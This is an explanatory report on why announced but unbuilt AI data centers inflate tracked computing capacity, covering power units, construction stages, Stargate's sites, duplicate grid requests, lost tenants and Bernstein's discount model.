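# Announced but Unbuilt AI Data Centers as a Source of Error in Tracking Computing Capacity

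## What compute trackers count, and how an announcement enters the count

An AI data center is one or more buildings full of the specialized chips that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence models. Compute is the chips' capacity for calculation. Governments, researchers and investors want to know how much compute exists, where it is and who controls it, but there is no complete public register, so they rely on the information they can get. Much of it concerns announced capacity, which is computing or power capacity that a company or government has said it will build, whatever its current state.

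Announced capacity can be far larger than working capacity. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* reports that in April 2026, applications to connect very large electricity users to the Texas grid totaled 445.8 gigawatts (GW), while the large users already drawing power totaled 5.9 GW. By June, applications had reached about 474 GW, some 90% of it for data centers, according to the grid's operator, ERCOT (2026). The June total is more than five times the Texas grid's record demand.

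### Who keeps count, and why

The most detailed public count comes from Epoch AI, a research organization. Its staff find sites through company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media posts, then use satellite images and permits to estimate what is there. At the end of November 2026, the count covered 99 sites. Epoch AI also keeps an older list of chip clusters, which draws on press releases and news articles. That list labels future clusters "Planned", so an announced cluster can be included even if nothing has been built.

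Commercial analysts sell similar work. The research firm SemiAnalysis offers companies a data center model for forecasting and business intelligence, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Investors care when a site opens because it earns nothing before then. Vantor (2026), a satellite imagery company, markets its pictures to financial firms as a way to follow construction before anyone reports on it.

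Grid operators and utilities need to forecast how much power customers will draw, where, and in which year. An announced project usually reaches them as a large-load request, which is an application to connect a very large user. The pending requests form the connection queue. Errors in the forecast affect household bills. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2025), which represents utility customers, warned PJM, the grid operator for a large part of the eastern United States, that the proposed additions for data centers would raise costs in the capacity auction then scheduled for June 2026 and lead to extra transmission lines. The office wanted projects to reach milestones, such as control of a site, before PJM included them in the forecast.

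National governments have broader uses for the number, including energy planning and judging foreign competitors. Some researchers care less about the total than about whose it is. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), for instance, reviews 775 data center projects outside the United States to determine how often American and Chinese companies run or supply them.

Tracking compute is also practice for verifying an international agreement. If states ever agreed to limit AI development, each would want to check on the others, preferably without asking permission. In arms control, a state's own methods of monitoring others without access to their territory, such as satellites, are called national technical means, a phrase that dates from the US–Soviet agreements of the 1970s. The term excludes inspections, because the inspected state has to let the inspectors in. *Verification methods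 for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) applies the term to AI and lists five such methods: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence.

Civilian trackers already do some of this with commercial images and public records. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes building a tracking system now so that it is ready if an agreement comes, and cites the SemiAnalysis model as close to such a system. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes using open sources and satellite images more narrowly, to pick out suspect sites for inspectors to visit. This narrower role seems the safer one to expect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rates satellite detection of data center construction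 as achievable within a year, but doubts that images can distinguish AI data centers from other kinds.

### Five units that do not convert cleanly

The developer of Redfield, a hypothetical campus, has announced 1 GW, and 100 megawatts (MW) of that is running. The 1 GW figure would be ambiguous even if the other 900 MW were certain to be built.

Redfield's gigawatt may mean facility power, which is everything the site can draw, including power for cooling and lighting, or IT power, which is the power available to the computing equipment. Epoch AI converts between them with a ratio called peak PUE (power usage effectiveness), which it sets by default at 1.2 for hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, and 1.4 for everyone else. If the gigawatt is facility power and Redfield's ratio is 1.4, the computing equipment gets 714 MW. Both figures are capacities, and Epoch AI estimates that a site's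 average draw is typically 60–80% of capacity.

Power is also only a rough guide to computing capacity. Trackers usually measure compute in H100-equivalents, each equal to the peak performance of one Nvidia H100 chip. In late November 2026, the Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, had more IT power than the Stargate site at Abilene, Texas (1,037 MW against 824 MW), but less compute (818,000 H100-equivalents against 1,019,000), because the two sites run different chips. The Redfield press release is consistent with three estimates of the finished site's compute. It would hold about 560,000 H100-equivalents at New Carlisle's ratio of compute to IT power, about 880,000 at Abilene's, or over 1.2 million at Abilene's if the announced gigawatt meant IT power.

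The H100-equivalent compares chips by their peak speed at one kind of arithmetic. In the notes to its cluster list, Epoch AI says the unit is not well defined and is better for a rough sense of scale than for precision.

A chip count means little without the model of chip, and even the model name can be ambiguous. Nvidia's GB200 "superchip" contains two B200 processors, and the server sold as the GB200 NVL72 contains 72 B200s. A claim of "50,000 GB200s" could therefore mean either 50,000 or 100,000 processors.

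Dollars are the least precise unit for measuring compute, but sometimes the only one available. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* weights projects by investment value, assuming that money is proportional to compute, but acknowledges that bulk discounts and local construction costs distort that relationship. Converting dollars to gigawatts also depends on which kind of power is counted. In Epoch AI's model, a gigawatt of IT power costs about $38 billion, and a gigawatt of facility power about $30 billion.

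### From announcement to use

After announcing a data center, a developer has to acquire land, an agreement for power, and permits. Construction then produces a shell, which is a finished building with or without power equipment and chips inside. The site becomes energized capacity once it has a power connection and can run equipment. The remaining steps are installing the chips and putting them to use. Trackers call everything on their lists that is not yet operating the pipeline, so the same total can include an empty field and a building two weeks from opening.

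The Texas figures for April 2026 show how unevenly projects spread across the stages.

| Stage in the Texas queue | GW | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| No studies submitted | 321.0 | 72% |
| Under review by the grid operator | 93.7 | 21% |
| Study requirements met | 22.0 | 5% |
| Approved to energize, not yet operating | 3.2 | 0.7% |
| Observed energized | 5.9 | 1.3% |

Even the last row, "observed energized," depends on how load is measured. The operator adds up the highest load each user has ever drawn, according to ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026). When it added up each user's peak for a single month instead, the total was 3.9 GW.

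The stages also do not always happen in the same order. Satellite images of Ajman in the United Arab Emirates show fenced construction yards in May 2024, five months before the developer, Khazna, announced the project. Chips can arrive before there is a powered building to put them in. TechRadar reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company had chips in inventory that it could not plug in because it lacked "warm shells", meaning buildings with power ready.

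A large campus also has buildings at different stages at the same time, so no single status label fits it. In March 2026, Epoch AI recorded two buildings operating at Abilene, two that looked complete but were not fully operational, a fifth with light construction work still going on, and a sixth without its cooling units.

### Five ways to get Redfield wrong

Suppose Redfield's developer said the full gigawatt would open in 2027 but has land and power for only the first 100 MW. The rest is a speculative project, one announced without secured land, power, permits, finance or a customer. If the developer drops it, a tracker that listed it has counted 900 MW that does not exist. It is hard to rule out this error using a queue of requests for grid power. New Project Media's *ERCOT large-load requests climb to 438 GW* reports that officials in Texas told their board they have only minimal information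 on many requests.

The developer may also start building but stop at 400 MW. The wrong size is then easier to miss, because the project is real and anyone can photograph it. Confusing units also overstates capacity. A tracker who records Redfield's gigawatt of facility power as IT power adds 286 MW of computing equipment that nobody planned.

A tracker can record a project correctly except for its opening date. If a gigawatt expected in 2027 does not arrive until 2030, the count for 2030 is correct, but the counts for 2027, 2028 and 2029 are wrong. Khazna first said that Ajman would operate by the third quarter of 2025; six months later it gave December 2026 for the initial phase. Phased openings cause a related error. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) points out that companies do not always say when each part of a campus will open. A tracker who counts all of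 Redfield on the day its first building opens overstates its operating capacity by a factor of ten.

The same capacity can be counted twice even if no one makes a false statement. Redfield's developer may ask two utilities for the same gigawatt to see which is cheaper or faster. A cloud company that leases the campus may announce it again, and so may the AI developer that rents the chips. London Economics International (2025), a consultancy, found that developers have an incentive to file duplicate requests in different jurisdictions, and concluded that forecasts of data center demand tend to be too high. Peter Freed, formerly Meta's director of energy strategy, said in Latitude Media's *Phantom data centers are flooding the load queue* that technology companies receive the same project as a bid several times and take a while to notice.

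Finally, a tracker can get the total right but attribute it to the wrong party. Redfield's announcement might name a famous AI developer as the customer, while a cloud company owns the chips and rents half of them to someone else. Such arrangements are often secret. Epoch AI's records listed a chip owner for 86 of 96 sites but a user for only 71, with some users marked as likely or speculative. This doesn't matter to a grid planner, since the power draw is the same, but it can reverse the result of a comparison between companies or countries.

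### Today's stock and tomorrow's forecast

All five errors can affect both a count of the stock, meaning the capacity operating now, and a forecast of later capacity, but they are much easier to remove from the stock. If a tracker has entered Redfield as 1 GW in operation, a satellite image showing one finished building and nine empty plots should expose the mistake. To forecast Redfield's capacity in 2028, the tracker has to choose a number between 100 MW and 1 GW, and no image taken today can show which number is right.

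A count of the stock can also avoid using construction announcements. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* describes a worldwide estimate from January 2026 based on chip sales, which were derived from financial reports and analysts' figures. Missing sites probably distort site-by-site counts of the stock more than phantom sites do. Epoch AI, for example, estimates that the sites on its list hold 46% of the world's AI compute, with a plausible range from 30% to 79%.

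Forecasts cannot avoid relying on what companies say, and they rely on it more the further ahead they reach. Epoch AI limits the problem by leaving out planned sites until construction has started, which in practice restricts most of its view to the next two or three years. A treaty monitor might accept that limit, since it would mainly need to know what has already been built, although early warning would be useful. Grid planners cannot accept it, because the Texas requests run to 2033 and the operator has to decide which of them deserve new transmission lines long before there is a building to photograph.

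## Why capacity is announced and then not built

A company can attract investors and tenants by announcing a gigawatt campus, which costs very little compared with the tens of billions of dollars needed to build one. Forecasters who rely on company announcements therefore need to consider what companies gain by making them.

The industry calls announced gigawatts that nobody is likely to build "bragawatts". According to The Star's *How do you measure AI firms' gargantuan energy plans?*, people in the energy industry started using the word more than a decade ago for hopeless wind and solar projects. Waldemar Szlezak, head of infrastructure at the private equity firm KKR, later applied it to AI in a Financial Times column urging investors to look at what the power grid could supply. Some executives now use it to disparage their competitors' projects.

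Some of the missing capacity was announced simply to boast, but much of it comes from hedging. Developers and tenants keep several options open, knowing that they will drop some of them.

### Stargate since January 2025

OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) introduced Stargate as a new company that "intends to invest $500 billion over the next four years" in US AI infrastructure, starting with $100 billion immediately. Its backers, including the cloud company Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank, initially aimed for 10 GW, according to MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* (2026). The MEED article describes the giant announcements of 2025 partly as a way to raise capital. A round sum in the hundreds of billions suits that purpose, and a stated intention to invest does not oblige anyone to spend the money.

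In April 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) counted seven US sites with more than 9 GW planned by 2029. The table compares those plans with the latest record of each site.

| Site | Planned facility power | Latest recorded state |
|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | All eight buildings probably running, November 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 GW | Construction well under way, October 2026 |
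| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | Under construction, September 2026 |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | Under construction, nothing online, July 2026 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | Foundation work, February 2026 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | Foundation work, March 2026 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 GW | Some land cleared, February 2026 |

Abilene is Stargate's most successful site so far. Oracle said in September 2026 that it had delivered six of the eight buildings there, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) estimates from the pace of construction that the last two were running by November. If no building had opened at the other six sites by then, Stargate's US realization rate (the share of announced capacity operating by a stated date) was about one-eighth. That rate doesn't mean the project is failing, because it has until 2029 to finish.

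Oracle's Larry Ellison said in January 2025 that the Abilene site could grow to 20 buildings. But The Information later reported that the grid could supply only eight until new transmission lines were built, which would take years.

The Lordstown project has shrunk more. In September 2025, Construction Dive reported the companies' claim that it was on track to operate in 2026. Five months later, a satellite image showed no large-scale data center construction. The site is mainly a factory for servers and data center equipment, and Epoch AI expects its data center to stay below 0.3 GW.

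The New Mexico campus is a substantial project, but its schedule has slipped. Bisnow's *OpenAI Identifies 5 New Data Center Sites For $500B Stargate Venture* gave 2026 as the expected delivery date. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* (2026) now projects the end of 2028. SemiAnalysis's *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) forecasts first power in 2029 because of trouble with a gas pipeline.

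Construction at the Shackelford County campus was under way before its power supplier had permission to generate enough electricity for it. Thomas (2026), in *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant*, reports that the supplier received a permit for 2,582 MW of gas engines in November 2026. The previous permit was for 709 MW, less than half of what the campus needs. Until that month, a photograph of active construction would have been poor evidence for the full 2 GW.

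Outside the United States, the group halted planned data centers in Britain and Norway, according to MEED. OpenAI has also kept adding plans. In August 2026 it signed a 20-year lease on another campus in Ohio. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) describes the campus as a 10 GW site, but OpenAI's own figure was for at least 10 GW of new energy infrastructure to support the site, which is not the same as 10 GW of computing equipment. The first 800 MW of computing capacity is due in 2028, and construction should run through 2032.

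### How many gigawatts $500 billion buys

When a company announces only a sum of money, a tracker has to estimate the capacity by dividing that sum by a cost per gigawatt. At Epoch AI's rate of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, $500 billion buys about 13 GW. Abilene's estimated cost of $31.2 billion for 824 MW works out to about the same rate. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for these data centers, has told investors that a gigawatt costs $50–60 billion. At that price, $500 billion buys only 8 to 10 GW.

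The investment research firm Bernstein supports the lower cost. It estimates about $35 billion per gigawatt, as reported in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), so the $500 billion would buy 14 GW. Bernstein says the estimates differ because Nvidia was probably thinking of future chips, which will cost more per gigawatt. Nvidia's 2026 keynote in Taipei fits that explanation. In the transcript published as CEOInterviews' *William Dally on AI infrastructure investment*, the speaker puts the current cost at $50–60 billion per gigawatt and expects it to reach $80–100 billion soon. At the expected cost, $500 billion would buy 5 or 6 GW.

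The best rate depends on when the money is spent. Epoch AI's rate suits a campus like Abilene, which is full of chips from 2025 and 2026, but may be too low for one that opens in 2028. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* (2026) nevertheless applies almost the same rate to Milam County, projecting 857 MW for $32.5 billion at the end of 2028. It also projects about 2.5 million H100-equivalents there, compared with 1 million at Abilene, from nearly the same power. If Nvidia is right about prices, Stargate could fall well short of 13 GW and still have as much compute as someone in 2025 would have expected.

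Announced sums also cover different things. Data Center Frontier's *Scaling Stargate* gives $25 billion for the developer's project in Shackelford County, Texas, and $165 billion for the one in New Mexico. The two campuses are similar in size, and Epoch AI's estimates of their power imply $12.5 billion per gigawatt in Texas and $75 billion in New Mexico. The Texas figure appears to cover buildings without chips. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* puts the usual cost of an empty building with power at $9–11 billion per gigawatt. The New Mexico figure is high even for a campus full of chips, and may include replacing them over the life of the lease. A tracker who divided both sums by $38 billion per gigawatt would estimate the New Mexico campus at more than six times the size of the Texas one.

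OpenAI's overall spending plans have changed even more than the cost of a gigawatt. The company said it had committed $1.4 trillion to data centers worldwide, then in February 2026 gave investors a target of about $600 billion by 2030. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reports that a private presentation from July gave a figure of $856 billion, 43% above February's. Some of the increase may come from a change of definition, since the July figure covers infrastructure as well as computing power.

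At $38 billion per gigawatt, those three totals come to 37 GW, 16 GW and 23 GW. The conversion is crude, partly because OpenAI rents much of its capacity instead of building it. Still, a tracker who used it to update a forecast after each announcement would have removed 21 GW and then added back 7 GW without checking any sites.

### Campuses with little behind them

Stargate at least had famous companies behind it. Many developers announce a campus in the hope of finding some.

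In March 2025, the Energy Abundance Development Corporation announced Data City, a 5 GW campus in Laredo, Texas, with the first 300 MW to open in 2026. In January 2026, Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) listed it among the seven largest data center campuses planned anywhere. When Knuhtsen and colleagues checked in June 2026, they found no news since the announcement, no sign of work in satellite images, and little on the company's website except a contact button.

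In June 2025, APR Energy announced a potential 400 MW campus in Texas, with the first phase planned for early 2026. It was still looking for data center developers, hyperscalers and AI companies to join the project, so the announcement reads more like an advertisement than a construction schedule. A year later, there had been no news of the project. A company seeking partners has good reason to understate how long a project will take. Knuhtsen and colleagues note that getting from buying land to a finished data center can take more than four years.

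Cloudburst's campus in San Marcos, Texas, differs because work there has begun. The company announced 1.2 GW in February 2025 but promised only 50 MW by the third quarter of 2026, a deadline later moved to the fourth quarter. It broke ground in November 2025, and the county approved the project, worth more than $10 billion, in April 2026. By June, construction of the first shell had not started, so the 50 MW was almost certain to be late. Some public estimates nevertheless had the full 1.2 GW opening in 2026, which was 1,150 MW more than Cloudburst itself had promised for that year.

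Huge Texan campuses from little-known developers can't all be dismissed, as GW Ranch shows. Pacifico Energy announced the project in Pecos County in August 2025, and Uptime Institute listed it directly below Data City, with both at 5 GW. By November 2026, Thomas was describing it as Amazon's. That doesn't guarantee that 5 GW will be built, but it makes GW Ranch a much stronger prospect than Data City, which nobody could have known from the two list entries.

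### One project in several queues

Developers who intend to build also inflate the numbers by applying to several utilities for the same project, because they do not know which will connect them first. In Northern Virginia, the wait for a connection has grown from two years to as much as seven, according to Cleanview, and Ohio's largest utility stopped taking requests for a time. A developer who applied in only one place and faced a seven-year wait would lose the customer.

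Suppose the developer of Redfield, the hypothetical 1 GW campus, finds suitable land in three states. It takes an option on each plot and files a large-load request for 1 GW with each local utility. Each utility studies its request and offers a connection date. The developer goes ahead with the site that has the earliest date, and either withdraws the other two requests or keeps them as backups. Until it withdraws them, the connection queues contain 3 GW of requests for a 1 GW project. Each utility has a plausible request from a real company and can't see the other two requests unless the developer discloses them.

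Extra requests to utilities cost almost nothing compared with building a data center. Texas tightened its rules with Senate Bill 6, which requires proof of site control and a study fee of at least $100,000. Three fees of that size would be less than a thousandth of one percent of the cost of a one-gigawatt data center. Reserving equipment costs much more. Knuhtsen and colleagues have heard that buyers of on-site power systems now commonly pay 10–15% in advance, so an equipment order is much better evidence of a real project than a request to a utility.

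Developers may also ask one utility for more power than they currently need. If Redfield has a customer for 100 MW and hopes for more, it can request the full gigawatt now to avoid joining the back of the queue later. Latitude Media describes such oversized requests as a hedge. Customers also request more capacity than they need from developers when they overestimate their peak needs. Chris Sharp, chief technology officer of the data center company Digital Realty, told the outlet that he expects "very big challenges and failures" when customers leave that capacity unused.

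It is hard to tell how much of any queue is duplicated. Officials in Texas know little about many of the requests they hold, so an outsider has little chance of matching one to a duplicate in another state. The best evidence is how developers behave. Knuhtsen and colleagues say that large operators normally hold land in several places. When local opposition makes one site too difficult, the operator often quietly drops it and moves the project to another.

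### When a tenant leaves

A signed lease is better evidence that a data center will be built than a queue request, because a tenant has promised to pay. A letter of intent is weaker evidence than a lease because it is often not binding. But tenants hedge too, and leases can fall through.

The best-known example is Microsoft. In February 2025, analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported that the company had canceled leases for a couple of hundred megawatts with at least two data center operators. Microsoft replied that it might adjust its plans in some places but would keep growing, and that it still expected to spend more than $80 billion on infrastructure that fiscal year. In March, the analysts reported that Microsoft had abandoned projects totaling about 2 GW in the United States and Europe over the previous six months. In April, according to Latitude Media, Microsoft said it was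 pausing construction of data centers in New Albany, Ohio.

The analysts attributed Microsoft's retreat from 2 GW of data center capacity largely to its decision not to take on more of OpenAI's training work, though many people read it as a sign that demand for AI computing was weakening. OpenAI still wanted compute and was arranging to get it from Oracle. The analysts also said that Google had taken over some of the abandoned space abroad and Meta some in the United States, so a tracker who deleted the whole 2 GW would have deleted real data centers along with the abandoned plans.

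A year later, Microsoft was the company that stepped in after another withdrew. In September 2025, TechRepublic's *OpenAI Expands Stargate With Five New Data Centers Across the US* reported that Oracle planned to add 600 MW at Abilene for OpenAI. OpenAI canceled the expansion in March 2026. The site's developer, Crusoe, then signed up Microsoft for the adjacent land, where Epoch AI puts the capacity at 900 MW. (The two figures may count different kinds of power.) The change matters a great deal for tracking who controls compute, but removing the expansion from a count of total capacity when OpenAI withdrew would have been a mistake, provided that Microsoft's buildings go up. OpenAI also decided to put its share of the capacity at other sites. If both companies build, the cancellation will have led to more construction than the original plan.

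Developers don't always replace a lost tenant so quickly. Fermi America is planning an 11 GW campus at Amarillo, Texas, the largest on Uptime Institute's list. In late 2025, its first prospective tenant ended a $150 million agreement to help fund construction, and The Information reported a sharp fall in Fermi's shares. Losing this tenant was a worse sign than OpenAI's withdrawal from Abilene, because Fermi had no working campus to show the next customer.

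Some landlords now get protection against losing a tenant. Nvidia has reportedly agreed to cover the losses of the owner of the Ohio campus that OpenAI leased in August 2026 if OpenAI drops the lease and no other tenant appears. According to Deutscher, Nvidia would pay up to $105 billion if the owner had to sell the site for less than its value. This guarantee gives the owner less reason to stop building if OpenAI leaves.

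### One campus, many announcements

The developer, cloud company and AI company behind a campus each announce it because each has its own investors to impress. If the companies also belong to a larger program, the same capacity can appear in the program's total.

Stargate's first nine months show how quickly double counting can inflate a total. The partners initially promised 10 GW. In July 2025, Oracle and OpenAI announced an "additional" 4.5 GW, which would bring the project to more than 5 GW of the 10 GW already promised, according to Fox Business' *Trump's AI vision takes shape*. In September, OpenAI and its partners announced five new sites. Three of them, together with Abilene, came to more than 5.5 GW, but most of the new capacity came from the July agreement, according to E&E News' *Trump-backed ‘Stargate’ project unveils plans for 5 AI sites*. Someone adding up the headlines would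 have counted 20 GW by the end of September, even though the July and September figures were both part of the original 10 GW.

The branding made this worse, because OpenAI introduced Stargate as a company but soon used the name for separate deals with different owners. The commentator M.G. Siegler complained that the joint venture and the agreements were being "muddled together", and wrote that Stargate still existed only in name.

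The same problem occurs at a single site, the New Mexico campus. BorderPlex Digital Assets and STACK Infrastructure were developing it as Project Jupiter, which the county approved in September 2025. About a week later, OpenAI and its partners presented it as one of the new Stargate sites. Bisnow reported that Oracle had signed an 18-year lease. Two more companies appear in the official paperwork. Acoma applied for the air permits, and Green Chile Ventures, which Knuhtsen and colleagues think is probably an Oracle subsidiary, holds the gas pipeline contract. Even if every source were accurate, a tracker who searched by company could count the same 2.2 GW four times, under BorderPlex, STACK, Oracle and OpenAI, for a total of 8.8 GW.

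## The view that most announced capacity is speculative

Since data centers are so easy to announce, the simplest correction is to cut the published total. Many analysts who follow the industry for investors and energy companies do this, often by half or more, because they think the totals are plainly impossible. Oliver Kerr, who runs the North American business of the consultancy Aurora Energy Research, put all the data center plans in North America at 780 GW, nearly half of them in Texas. "This is not a realistic scenario by any means," he said (Miller 2026, *Data Centers and Power*).

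### The case for cutting the total

The US grid can't connect anything like 780 GW soon. BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, estimates in *Six things to know about BNEF's new US data center capacity outlook* that the most data center demand the grid has ever connected in one year is about 10 GW. At that pace, 780 GW would take about 78 years. Developers can get around the grid by burning gas on site, and they have announced 124 GW of gas plants to do so. But BloombergNEF could match only 56% of that capacity to a target opening date.

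Many of the companies planning data centers have never run one. These newcomers account for 145 GW of the 277 GW on Aurora's shorter list. Another 51 GW belongs to companies that plan to add between 10 and 500 times their present capacity. The remaining 81 GW belongs to operators that plan to add less than 10 times their present capacity.

Financing is another source of doubt. *Blackstone sets the standard for data center exits*, by the research firm Sightline Climate, describes what the investment firm Blackstone looks for when it buys a finished data center: a tenant with a strong credit rating, on a lease of 10 to 20 years. Lenders can use that standard to decide what to finance. Sightline Climate counts 60 GW of planned capacity that falls short of it, including the Fermi America campus in Amarillo, whose co-founder and chief executive has since left.

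The energy industry also cancels many of the projects it announces. In 2025 alone, US developers canceled roughly 266 GW of announced capacity, according to the broker Marex (2026). Marex attributes the inflated data center totals to bottlenecks, optimism and deliberate overstatement.

The skeptics' best evidence is what companies are building. Dillard (2026), in *数据中心项目管道* ("Data center project pipeline"), gives the April 2026 figures from Bernstein's monthly tracker of North American projects. Companies had plans for 295 GW on which they had not begun construction, and another 59 GW under construction. Hyperscalers and colocation companies, which rent out space in data centers they run, accounted for 27% of the planned capacity but 68% of the capacity under construction. Local opposition had stalled 32 GW, or 11% of the planned capacity, compared with 1% a year earlier.

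That comparison is imperfect because many of the plans were very new. Planned capacity had more than tripled in a year, from 94 GW, and it can take more than four years to get from buying land to a finished building. Some newcomers may have nothing under construction because they only started last winter.

### Bernstein's model

In October 2026, a Bernstein team led by the analyst Madison Rezaei assessed 8,858 projects in North America, covering 586 GW of capacity that companies had announced, were building or were holding land for. The team judged 199 GW of it, or 34%, credible. The most detailed account is *美国近70%的数据中心计划是造假？* ("Are nearly 70% of US data center plans fake?", 2026), an article from the Shanghai news site 观察者网 that draws on reports in the Financial Times and Business Insider.

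Bernstein removed the other 387 GW for four reasons.

| Reason for removing capacity | GW removed |
|---|---|
| Early stage of development | 198 |
| Quality of the tenant | 113 |
| Developer's record | 48 |
| State regulation | 28 |

The four numbers add up to 387, so Bernstein must have assigned each lost gigawatt to a single reason. Many projects presumably have more than one problem. An early project with no tenant, in a state that is turning against data centers, could belong in any of three rows. The 28 GW for state regulation may be small only because Bernstein had already removed most of the vulnerable projects for other reasons, so it doesn't show that politics matters little.

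Bernstein scored each developer from 0 to 5 on four measures, weighted 35% for power supply, 30% for capital, 25% for leases and 10% for execution. It treats hyperscalers, Apple and the leading colocation companies as 5s. Bernstein expects developers scoring 4 to 5 to build 68% of what they plan. Developers scoring 0 to 1 have announced 142 GW, nearly a quarter of the whole list, and Bernstein expects them to build 7 GW of it, or 5%.

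The split by type of company is almost as stark. Hyperscalers and colocation companies announced 37% of the capacity but hold 76% of what Bernstein finds credible, which implies that they will build about 70% of their plans. Other developers announced 308 GW, of which Bernstein believes 33 GW. (Those two groups leave about a tenth of the list unexplained.)

A weight of 10% for execution seems low in a model whose central idea is that only some developers build what they announce. Perhaps Bernstein thinks that a company with power, money and a signed lease can easily hire a capable builder.

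### Almost everything depends on one guess

Companies have so far only announced 497 of the 586 GW. Bernstein expects them to build about a quarter of that, or 124 GW. Adding the 75 GW that it considers credible and under construction gives 199 GW. The 75 GW is fairly safe because people have already spent money on it. The one-quarter share is a judgment, and the total changes a lot if it is wrong.

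| Share of the 497 GW that companies build | Total, with the 75 GW | Share of the 586 GW |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 125 GW | 21% |
| 25% (Bernstein) | 199 GW | 34% |
| 40% | 274 GW | 47% |

Each percentage point equals 5 GW, or about four campuses the size of Abilene. Bernstein puts credible capacity at 3.4 times what exists now, which implies that about 59 GW exists. The top and bottom rows are both defensible guesses, but they differ by 149 GW, about two and a half times existing capacity.

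People who think the skeptics are too gloomy mostly agree with them about construction. SemiAnalysis' *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) criticizes other forecasts as too pessimistic, yet it puts construction at 60 GW, below Bernstein's 75 GW. The two firms may not cover the same territory. *US grid constraints towards 40GW*, also from SemiAnalysis, treats only a few of the campuses of 5 GW or more as real. The two sides disagree mainly about the 497 GW and how quickly any of it will be built.

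Bernstein discounts two-thirds of the capacity on its list but still expects a huge boom, with 199 GW built over five to ten years. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that the United States will complete 183 GW by 2032 and another 118 GW later. If construction takes only five years, Bernstein's forecast for 2032 is slightly higher, although it covers all of North America. Even over ten years, Bernstein's forecast would require about 20 GW a year, twice the most that the US grid has ever connected in a year.

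### A discount only fits its own list

Several other firms have published a capacity total and the share being built or expected to be built, and these shares seem like they should be comparable. CleanTechnica's *Good News* (2026) cites the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie's figure that 33% of 241 GW of disclosed capacity is under active development. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Wall Street's $800 Billion AI Data Center Bet Is Showing Cracks* (2026) projects that companies will build 84 GW out of 157 GW by 2030. FXStreet's *148 gigawatts announced, 12 running* (2026) reports 148 GW announced, 12 GW running and 20.6 GW under construction.

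| Total on the list | Share | What the share measures |
|---|---|---|
| 586 GW (Bernstein) | 34% | Capacity that companies will eventually build |
| 277 GW (Aurora) | 48% | Plans of companies that already run data centers |
| 241 GW (Wood Mackenzie) | 33% | Capacity under active development now |
| 157 GW | 54% | Capacity that companies will build by 2030 |
| 148 GW | 22% | Capacity running or under construction |

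Bernstein and Wood Mackenzie both seem to find that a third of announced capacity is real, but they are answering different questions about different lists. A third is 80 GW on Wood Mackenzie's list and almost 200 GW on Bernstein's. Applying the 34% to another firm's total gives a meaningless number.

The totals differ mostly because the lists contain different things. In April 2026, Bernstein's tracker had 66 GW of plans in Texas, while the state's connection queue had 446 GW of requests. Bernstein counted projects, while the grid operator counted applications, and one project can generate several applications. Aurora's two totals probably differ for the same reason, since Kerr's 780 GW draws heavily on the Texas grid. Bernstein's October list also includes land companies are holding in reserve, which many people wouldn't call an announcement. The totals also differ because the lists date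 from different times, and a list from early 2026 was badly out of date by October.

EconoTimes' *An Estimate Puts U.S. Data-Center Buildout at 35% of Announced Capacity* gives a figure from October 2026 that covers "thousands" of planned facilities, without naming who produced it. This is probably the same estimate as the 35% that Bernstein's model gave in August, so the 35% should not count as independent support for the 34%.

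The same article mentions a Goldman Sachs estimate that about half the capacity planned for the next few years might be ready on schedule. Robb (2026) reports in *Why Half of All Planned Mega Data Centers May Never Be Built* that Uptime Institute considers half of all planned data centers to be in doubt. These two estimates aren't equivalent either. Goldman's is about whether capacity is ready on time, so it counts a campus that opens a year late as a failure, while Bernstein's counts it as a success.

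### Ohio asks for money

These shares are all opinions about what developers would do if somebody made them commit. In Ohio, somebody did.

The utility AEP Ohio stopped accepting new data center connections in 2023, citing the limits of its grid. Developers had expressed interest in more than 30 GW, about three times the peak demand of all its existing customers combined. In July 2025, the state's utility regulator, PUCO (2025), ordered special terms for data centers, and AEP Ohio then asked the developers whether they were still interested.

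Developers first had to request a formal study within 45 days and pay for it. Vorys, a law firm, put the fee at between $10,000 and $100,000, and warned that anyone who missed the deadline would go to the back of the line. Developers requested studies for 13.0 GW at 36 sites. AEP Ohio then showed them the contracts. A customer had to sign for 12 years, agree to minimum charges and pay a penalty equal to three years of payments if it left early, according to New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further*. Customers without strong credit also had to put up collateral. By February 2026, developers had signed for 5.6 GW.

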